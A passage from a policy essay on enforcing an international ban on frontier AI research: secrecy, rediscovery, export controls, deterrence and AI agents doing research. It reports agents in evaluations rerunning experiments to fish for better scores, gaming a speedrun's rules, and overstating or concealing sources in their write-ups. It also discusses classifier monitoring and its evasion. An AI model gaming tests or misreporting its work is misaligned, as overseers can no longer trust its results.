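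Skills also become products over time. Dennis's example is PCR, a way of copying DNA. At first, laboratories needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they can buy a machine. AI developers have built much of their skill into free software that splits a model among many chips, saves its progress and restarts after a failure.

The need for tacit knowledge should therefore do little to stop a banned idea from spreading, but it could slow down anyone who tries to use the idea in a very large model. It would hinder three academics who have never managed a large cluster much more than a state that can recruit from its own AI companies.

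The skill is also unlikely to fade under the draft treaty. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined two generations in which nobody designed a weapon. The treaty would let developers keep training models of up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approved methods, so engineers would still practise on clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips. A complete halt to training would erode more skill, but it would also mean giving up much more.

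### Finding the same thing twice

Even perfect secrecy can't prevent someone else from having the same idea. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton later argued that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. These lists depend on how loosely their compilers define "the same discovery." They also leave out discoveries made by only one person, so they can't show how often an idea depended on someone who could easily have missed it.

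AI has clear examples. In December 2013 and January 2014, teams in Amsterdam and London separately published the variational autoencoder, a way of training networks to generate images. Another case involves a single line of mathematics:

f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

The SiLU function, also called Swish, determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input. Two researchers described it in 2016, a second team proposed it in early 2017, and a group at Google found it again that October by having a computer search through possible functions. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use a version of it. Suppressing the 2016 paper would have delayed the function's publication by less than a year.

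Rediscovery is easier for people who know what to look for. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released a reasoning model and described how they had trained it. Their engineers may have picked up hints from elsewhere, but they already knew from o1 that the approach was worth a lot of computing. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the same effect with nuclear weapons, where the bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to turn a modest research effort into an all-out one.

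The laser study has evidence on both sides. When the Canadians built a second, more sophisticated version of the laser, a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind. But neither had thought of the simpler first version, although Collins calls the idea very simple in retrospect.

How long a secret lasts depends on how many groups are looking. If k groups work on a problem and each has a chance r per year of finding the answer independently, the average wait is roughly:

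T = 1 / (k × r)

With 20 groups and a 10% yearly chance each, the wait is six months. If a ban left only two groups at work, it would be five years. Those two groups would also have fewer papers to read, which would probably lower their yearly chance. The historical lists come from open fields full of competitors, so they understate how well containment would work under a ban that had already driven most researchers out. But containment can't replace the ban, because hiding results while 20 groups keep working gains very little time.

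Even if a discovery never leaks, other people may make it independently. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept this from the public until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford independently published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a practical method soon afterwards.

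Another idea stayed secret longer, for 16 years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it quiet at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Few academics were working on ciphers in the 1970s, and the method stayed hidden until two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990.

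### What cryptography controls delayed

The Stanford and MIT papers alarmed the NSA, which was used to having the field almost to itself. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society that discussing such work at international meetings might break arms export rules. The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted both within months after protests.

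The two sides reached a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse.

Even if a researcher and his employer agree not to publish a discovery, one other person who has read the paper can release it. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, describing two new ciphers, to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But someone who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

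Commercial secrecy did a little better, protecting a cipher called RC4 for seven years. From 1987, RSA Data Security sold software that contained the cipher without revealing how it worked. The whole method fits in a few lines of code. In 1994, someone anonymously posted it to a mailing list, and programmers soon confirmed that it matched the commercial product.

The government had more success with products. American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992, they could easily sell mass-market programs abroad only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez needed eight days and spare time on about 120 computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with such a key. Most foreign users of the browser nevertheless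 had the weak version, because they could legally download only that one.

The export controls did not stop people from giving software away. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The controls didn't cover printed books, so his company later published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it and rebuilt the program. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government moved commercial encryption off the weapons list at the end of 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

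So the export rules on encryption delayed everyday use by several years but hardly slowed the spread of the underlying ideas. A research ban might likewise keep a leaked training method out of the products of OpenAI or DeepSeek, which would have a lot to lose and would have inspectors reading their code, but it would be far less able to keep the method from a hobbyist. Delaying most ordinary users of encryption was a partial success because the government mainly cared about those millions of people. An AI research ban could fail if just one hidden group had both the method and a large cluster.

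### Born secret

American law on nuclear weapons goes further than any rule on cryptography. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Scher cites this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting research ideas, along with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government bar an inventor from publishing a patent application.

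Applied to AI, the rule would make every significant improvement secret automatically, so publishing one would be an offence even if no official had reviewed it. If officials had to classify each new method individually, researchers could post methods before the officials acted. But much would depend on how the law defined a significant improvement. A physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns a bomb, but an engineer who makes a translation program train faster may not realise that the method would work for other AI systems too.

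In 1979, the government tested the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a small magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. In March, a federal judge blocked publication, despite the constitutional objections to censoring the press in advance.

The injunction lasted six months. The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than the magazine could have attracted, and MacKenzie notes that it also gave some of Morland's guesses a kind of official confirmation. Gathering information about the bomb became a cause among civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 weapons report on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had been placed because of a declassification mistake.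 In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained similar information. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. By the late 1980s, readers could buy an illustrated coffee-table book on hydrogen bomb design.

Morland's article didn't lead to a homemade hydrogen bomb, but secrecy had little to do with that. A builder would still have needed a working atomic bomb, which requires plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe control of those materials as the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips are the equivalent for large AI models. The treaty provides no such barrier below 16 H100s, so secrecy would have to prevent the spread on its own.

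An authority that went to court to suppress an AI method would also have to confirm that the method worked in order to explain why it was dangerous. The government created this problem for itself in Madison. The physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 avoided it by settling matters privately among people who already knew one another.

### Theft and imitation among AI companies

AI companies already try to contain their discoveries, and court cases provide some evidence of how well they succeed. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he had copied confidential files about its AI chips and the software that runs its data centres to a personal account, and he had ties to two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost two years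 after he began copying the files in May 2022, so the charges could not have stopped the files from spreading in the meantime. The conviction may deter other engineers, but it can't establish who else has seen the material.

Lawsuits over departing staff have had mixed results. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying xAI's files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited several employees to obtain xAI's secrets. The same judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI hadn't shown misconduct by OpenAI, but she allowed xAI to file a new version.

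These cases concern files, which leave a record when someone copies them, but an engineer who remembers that a method failed at large scale leaves no such record. American trade-secret law also allows people to discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product, so a ban would have to prohibit much that is now legal. Trade-secret law relies on companies that want to protect a commercial advantage. If a ban made the method worthless to its owner, the owner would have less reason to guard it, and the state would have to guard it instead.

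The gap of several months that Scher mentions between closed models and those with downloadable weights gives a rough idea of how fast AI capabilities spread, but it doesn't show how long a method stays secret. Developers of open models may find methods on their own, as happened with reasoning models. They can also copy capabilities without learning the method, by training on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Distillation would remain possible under the draft treaty, which lets companies keep serving their existing models, but it couldn't carry anyone past those models' capabilities.

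Other factors make the gap longer than the time a method stays secret. A company that learns a method today still needs months and many chips to train a model with it. Closed companies also leave some models unreleased, so a method may be older than the first public product that uses it.

Scher and colleagues used similar comparisons in 2025 to estimate what a halt by some countries would achieve. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to need a couple of years. Both estimates assume that the leaders stop while everyone else continues and has plenty of published research to learn from. A ban that also removed research from journals and public repositories would slow catching up, but only for people who hadn't already downloaded what they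 needed.

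## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Most ways of finding a secret research project depend on the people in it. They change jobs, answer questions, talk to friends and sometimes report their employers. If AI systems took over much of the work, a secret project would need fewer people. It would still need chips, and probably more of them, because it would also have to run the AI systems.

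### Fewer people to watch

When a government hires 50 researchers for a secret laboratory, their names disappear from other employers' payrolls and from conference programmes. If two researchers could do the same work with AI agents, job records would contain almost no sign of it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task on its own, writing and running programs and using the results to choose its next step. Interviews would also be less useful, because inspectors learn most by comparing the accounts of people who worked together, and there would be only two accounts to compare.

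Whistleblowing would weaken more than any other enforcement method, because fewer people would know about each project. If each member has a 1% chance per year of exposing a project, cutting the team from 50 people to one lowers the chance of exposure within three years from 78% to 3%. Even 3% is high, since a person working alone would have to report themselves. Offering whistleblowers rewards and asylum doesn't help if nobody else knows about the project.

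Scher writes that most AI research takes both experts and computing until AI systems are good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". He thinks AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Barnett likewise expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become far less effective.

Barnett also points out that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Inspectors could find every cluster big enough to train a model that can do AI research and still miss most of the clusters able to run one.

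### How much of the research can AI do?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI could discover a new training method. The test case was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and instructions to beat a strong existing method.

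On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements from rerunning the same experiment reduces the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Epoch AI put the gain from Fable 5's method at 2%, which is not a useful improvement. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days, enough for its owner to repeat the whole attempt.

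Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they overstated how new and useful their methods were. Someone working alone would have to check every result, which takes expertise. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. So today's agents may fail to make a method work even with a leaked description of it.

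In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less clearly defined problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model meets unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for renting chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

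The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty software on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

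Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and companies have since released better models. Still, the results suggest that a secret project might be able to replace most of its engineers with agents before it could do without someone with good research judgement. Many people with that judgement are on the short list of experts that inspectors could realistically interview. Agents that can handle the engineering also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge offers, although renting a few chips is much easier than managing 16,000.

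More recent tests show a similar split between engineering and judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the capability tests run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

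AI may already be speeding up research considerably inside a leading company. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic has far more chips than any private group, so the result is weak evidence of what AI agents could do with sixteen chips.

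METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem if they tried to explain publicly how a laboratory's agents were speeding up research.

Nobody will probably be able to say exactly when human experts stop mattering. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that specialists disagree about how AI research works, so new data may not settle whether a rapid acceleration is coming. Governments that wait for proof before extending a ban from people to AI systems might act too late.

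### Contests with a score

Research judgement matters less when attempts at a problem can be scored, because agents can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever works. Much small-compute research is like this, including the volunteer contest that produced the Muon optimiser. By April 2026, the contest's official history credited four records to AI agents, according to 4o4-ai's *evidence on ai r d progress from nanogpt*.

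In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search cut the time for a similar small training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 in ten rounds. The models proposing the changes soon ran out of good ideas, and further search only occasionally led to gains. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a record for training a small image classifier and also exploited the rules. Two earlier models had mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule.

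Agents do less well on broader tasks. *PostTrainBench* gives an agent ten hours and one H100 to improve a partly trained model. By March 2026, the best agent had scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for the model tested in September 2025, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). The developers of the partly trained models had reached 51.1%, presumably with much more computing. In November 2026, five models given 12 hours and H100s all fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research tasks, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

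Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much frontier progress comes from improving a known score and how much from open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving a known score, a person with eight chips and some AI agents could already contribute. But the MIT study of past progress attributed most of the gains to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which suggests that steady improvement was not the main source. A search for small improvements to the LSTM would probably not have led to the transformer.

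### Algorithms that need no training run

AI systems have recently found important algorithms without training any new model to test them. One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. The exponential time hypothesis is the widely held belief among computer scientists that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

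A second result from OpenAI concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n operations for a signal with n points. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method in that model can do better. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that a computer checked this proof too.

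Neither algorithm improves AI training, but both matter for enforcement because a proof can replace an experiment. An inspector looking for unapproved training runs would have found nothing suspicious in either project.

The closest equivalents in AI training are the nine techniques in Barnett's earlier study that needed negligible computing, most of which give the same answer with less time or memory. Models that are good at proofs might find more techniques like these. But a proof about the number of operations doesn't guarantee a faster program. For a signal with a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formulas suggest a roughly 4.5-fold saving. They leave out constant factors, which could cancel the saving, and the time a chip spends moving data. Someone would still have to time the program on a real chip, though that might take only minutes.

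Researchers and AI agents both have to train models to test most new training methods. For example, nobody knows how to prove in advance that a new optimiser will help a large language model learn better.

### Sixteen chips for thinking and testing

A secret project that uses agents needs chips both to run the agents and to test their ideas. According to Barnett, the weights of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 that the draft treaty lets people keep undeclared have 1,280 gigabytes in total. They could hold one copy of such a model, with about 280 gigabytes left for the agents' working memory. If each agent needed seven gigabytes, 40 could work at once, but no chips would be free for experiments. The owner would have to alternate between running agents and running experiments, or use a smaller model.

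Smaller models made for this work already exist. In August 2026, a team from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company released one with 35 billion parameters, as Sina's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026) reported. Stored at one byte per parameter, it fits on a single H100. One of the two project leaders was a fourth-year undergraduate.

The earlier formula for research effort shows roughly how much agents might help. One person with 16 H100s has a thousandth of the staff and chips of a company with 1,000 researchers and 16,000 H100s, so their research effort is 0.1% of the company's. Now suppose that agents do the work of 1,000 researchers for that person.

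| Elasticity σ | One person with 16 H100s | The same person with agents equal to 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.83 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

AI agents make a lone violator between ten and several hundred times more productive if thinking can partly replace computing, but make no difference if it can't. This estimate doesn't account for the chips needed to run the agents, and 16 H100s probably couldn't run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers.

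Larger experiments would occupy a cluster of 16 H100s for weeks. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for AI research agents, lists three sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. On 16 H100s, one run would take 15 days for the smallest task and 54 days for the largest, and an agent may need several runs to learn anything.

When AI systems do the research, chip monitoring becomes more important, and interviews and job records become less useful. But small clusters remain hard to find, and monitors that look for training would miss the agents' reasoning. An agent designing an optimiser is running inference, as a chatbot does when it answers a question about cooking. Barnett concludes that if models became able to automate AI research, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that can run them.

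### Reading requests to hosted models

Many people use AI models that run on a company's computers, so the company can check every request and output. Scher proposes running classifiers on both, and on the tools that the models use. Companies already have similar systems for other forbidden uses.

A classifier could flag a request to invent a new optimiser, compare network designs or measure how a training technique performs on models of several sizes. It would have more trouble with work that permitted projects also involve. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, spent much of their time searching the literature, repairing software and plotting results. A hospital programmer speeding up a scan-reading model may also write almost the same code as someone working on a general training method.

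Violations would be rare among ordinary requests. Suppose people start 10 million programming sessions a day on a company's models, and 100 involve banned research. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones every day. Looking at an account's work over several weeks should reduce the errors, because a research project leaves a longer pattern than a single question.

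Hosted agents also leave much better evidence than human researchers do. Owen and Bye could read transcripts of what the models had done and why. Fable 5 had described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", though it barely mentioned them in its write-up. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention SDPO when presenting its method, but the records showed that it had searched the code for that name. Inspectors can't get a similar record of a human researcher's thoughts from interviews.

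Scher warns that users or models may disguise their work to get past a classifier. He expects companies to find it easy to add AI research to their lists of forbidden uses, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that they monitor everything. China would want to know that OpenAI's own staff faced the same checks as its customers, and the United States would want the same assurance about DeepSeek.

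Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, which is an advantage for enforcement. Inspectors could record everything an agent does, test it with fake offers of banned work, or search its files without needing a warrant against a person. Few researchers would accept such treatment for decades. The advantage is clearest for agents working on their own inside a declared laboratory. When a member of the public types the requests, reading them also means reading that person's private work.

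### Research workers that anyone can download

These checks stop working when people download a model and run it on their own chips, because no company sees the requests. These users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

Downloadable models are only slightly weaker than the best hosted ones. In October 2026, the best of them scored about the same on cybersecurity as leading closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap in research skill is similar, a treaty that froze AI development would leave private users with agents roughly half a year behind the ones companies could still host.

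Scher suggests preventing anyone from building models that can automate research. For example, a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require finished models to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits would also make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses. The tests can't establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use or retrain it.

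If such models already exist, Scher's fallback is to stop their weights from spreading, through better security at companies and rules against publishing them. He doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. He also suggests chips that run only approved models. The closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record, and the restriction would cover only chips that inspectors had already found.

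Even an honest company couldn't prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because developers spread copies across many chips during training and save earlier versions as they go. Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before anyone trains a model able to automate AI research. He thinks that if someone published such a model and it was small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

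## How much would an imperfectly enforced ban slow progress?

Inspectors would miss some violators however many methods they combined, but a ban could still slow AI progress if most researchers obeyed it. The slowdown would depend on how much research continued and how much the remaining researchers could achieve without those who stopped.

### Why most researchers would stop

Scher argues that people would be much less willing to do this research if it were a crime. The draft treaty lets each country set its own penalties, which could include prison. The work would probably also become disreputable, and investors would pull out because of the legal and financial risk. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, gives no calculation for it, and says it depends on whether people expect governments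 to enforce the rules.

A rough calculation shows what the estimate requires. Companies produced 29 of the 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so suppose that they account for the same share of all research effort, about 81%. If 99% of company research stopped, along with 70% of everyone else's, the effort left would be:

0.81 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 6.5%

That falls within Scher's range, but both compliance rates are guesses. Almost nine-tenths of the remaining effort would come from people outside companies, who are also the hardest to monitor. If only half of them stopped, the total would rise to about 10%.

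Many people download films illegally because it is easy and they expect no consequences. Inventing a training method, however, takes months of skilled work, and a ban would remove most of the usual rewards, including a salary, publications and colleagues to discuss the problem with. Anyone who continued would need a strong personal motive or a secret employer.

The loss of company research could also matter more than one would expect from the number of people involved. Sanderson and colleagues argue that large organisations may be better at finding even those methods that work at any scale, because they can test many more ideas. They quote Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, on how researchers there tried ideas in small models, tested the promising ones in medium-sized models, and combined the best in a large one. A hidden group could try ideas in small models but would struggle to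 carry out the later steps.

### The chance of getting caught

Criminologists have long studied whether people respond more to the chance of punishment or to its harshness. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the chance matters more. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a later book chapter, refines this to the chance of getting caught, whatever punishment follows. He describes five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

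| Threat | Effect |
|---|---|
| Short jail terms, almost certain, for people who didn't pay court fines | Many more people paid |
| Terms of 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | Arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two such offences |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Adult instead of juvenile courts from age 18 in Florida | No significant drop in offending |
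| Adult instead of juvenile courts, in a national survey of young men | They thought jail more likely but reported no clear change in behaviour |

Later work broadly supports Nagin's ranking. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) puts the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) adds that most studies overlook how the three interact. The court fines are an example of this interaction, because the threat of jail worked when it was both almost certain and unpleasant.

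Suppose one law gives violators a 1% chance of 20 years in prison and another gives them a 10% chance of two years. Both average 0.2 years in prison per violator, but on this evidence the second law should deter more people. The treaty's drafters say that penalties may need to be severe, and even suggest that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such threats would probably add little deterrence for someone who expects never to be caught, and they could make members of a secret project afraid to confess.

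Deterrence should therefore be strongest at declared laboratories, where auditors and code reviews make discovery likely. There is some direct evidence on companies. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies when used alone, though the result varied between types of study. They recommend combining strategies, including "responsive regulation", in which regulators try persuasion first and harsher measures if a company doesn't cooperate. Someone with eight chips at home would face no regulator and a much smaller chance of discovery.

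These studies are an imperfect guide to an AI ban. Most of the prison studies compare harsher and milder penalties for acts that were already illegal, whereas Scher's estimate is about the effect of outlawing something that is now legal and respectable. That effect could be much larger. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Justice Department, points out that offenders often know little about the penalties they face. AI researchers would know more, because the authorities would explain the rules to them. Nagin also notes that people can lose their job and reputation because of an arrest, whatever the court decides. Most AI researchers have a lot to lose in this way.

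### When biologists paused their own research

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. They had no legal power to stop anyone, but Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

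The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The rules prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research bans voluntarily when they face a new threat they aren't sure they can contain.

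The moratorium shows that a research community can stop experiments quickly without inspectors. But it lasted only seven months and covered only a few types of experiment in a young field, and the researchers who proposed it expected to resume their work. The AI treaty would ask people to give up their main line of work for decades, and many of them think the danger is exaggerated.

In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to clone the gene for rat insulin. It broke the rules that followed the moratorium by using a carrier molecule that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones, repeated the work with approved material and published the result in June. Most people learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it that autumn. The delay was short, partly because the team still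 had the knowledge it had gained from making the first clones.

A voluntary agreement among academics also could not restrain a secret state programme. The Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, its hidden biological weapons organisation, at about the same time.

### A model of the slowdown

To see what a drop in effort might achieve, suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year at full effort, and that the growth rate varies as effort to the power k. If a ban leaves a fraction e of the original effort, the time needed for a tenfold gain is:

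T = ln 10 / (ln 3 × e^k) ≈ 2.1 / e^k years

Without a ban, e is 1 and the gain takes 2.1 years. With a ban, the time depends heavily on k, which describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work as their number grows. If k is 1, there is no duplication, and halving the effort halves the speed of progress. If k is 0.5, a hundred researchers make progress only ten times as fast as one, because many of them try the same ideas, so removing most of them slows progress less than it would if k were 1.

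| Effort left | k = 1 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 years | 12 years | 6.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 5% | 42 years | 20 years | 9.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 1% | 210 years | 66 years | 21 years | 6.6 years |

With 5% of the effort left, a tenfold gain would take about 42 years if k is 1 and about nine years if k is 0.5. The 625-fold gain that would let 16 chips do the work of 10,000 matters more for the treaty. It would take 5.9 years without a ban, but at 5% effort it would take 117 years if k is 1 and 26 years if k is 0.5. If efficiency grew tenfold a year at full effort, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the times under the ban would fall to 56 years and 12.5 years.

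If progress would otherwise be threefold a year, a treaty meant to delay the 625-fold gain for 30 years would therefore have to cut effort to 20% of its level without the treaty if k is 1, to 4% if k is 0.5, and to about 0.15% if k is 0.25. Even strict enforcement might not achieve the cut to 0.15%.

### How much do researchers duplicate one another?

Economists call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect, and most of their evidence about it comes from outside AI. In a 1993 paper, the economist Samuel Kortum cited estimates that 1% more research spending goes with 0.1% to 0.6% more patents. If k were in that range, a tenfold gain at 5% effort would take 2.8 to 12.6 years. But the number of patents is a poor measure of progress, because a minor improvement counts as much as a major one. Studies of individual companies can also miss how the research benefits others. The right value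 of k for AI could be higher.

AI's history doesn't settle the question. The number of researchers has grown enormously since 2012, but measured progress has not sped up to match. This may be because researchers duplicate much of one another's work, or because new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the second explanation is right, the model underestimates a ban's effect, because the few remaining researchers would face harder problems as they went on.

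Secrecy would lead to more duplicated research. Researchers avoid repeating one another's work partly by reading papers and hearing about failures. Secret teams could do much less of this, so ten of them might each spend a year on the same bad idea.

Research effort includes chips as well as people. Suppose violators have 5% of the researchers but only 0.1% of the computing used for experiments. The earlier formula for combining the two, with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, gives an effective effort of 0.7%. A tenfold gain would then take 25 years even if k is 0.5. The research ban and the limits on chips would therefore reinforce each other, unless researchers can easily replace experiments with thinking.

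### Breakthroughs, state laboratories and AI researchers

The model treats progress as smooth, but some of it comes in jumps, which a ban would make less frequent but not smaller. The transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain would equal eight years of ordinary progress at 5% effort with k at 0.5.

For illustration, suppose that discoveries of this size occur at random, on average once every ten years at full effort. The chance of at least one in a given decade is then 63%. At 5% effort, it falls to 20% if k is 0.5 and to 5% if k is 1. Such a discovery could therefore still occur within ten years under a well-enforced ban.

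The model also assumes that everyone who remains has average skill and equipment, but a covert state project could easily exceed that average. If a government secretly employed 250 researchers, they would equal 5% of the estimated technical staff at the leading AI companies. They could use a hidden data centre and copy the companies' earlier results. Such a project might progress at much more than 5% of the former pace, even if every private researcher in the world obeyed the law.

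AI agents could make the number of researchers matter less. If agents let each remaining researcher do the work of 20, 5% of the workforce would supply as much labour as the whole field did before the ban. Only the shortage of chips would still slow them.

### Necessary, or unenforceable?

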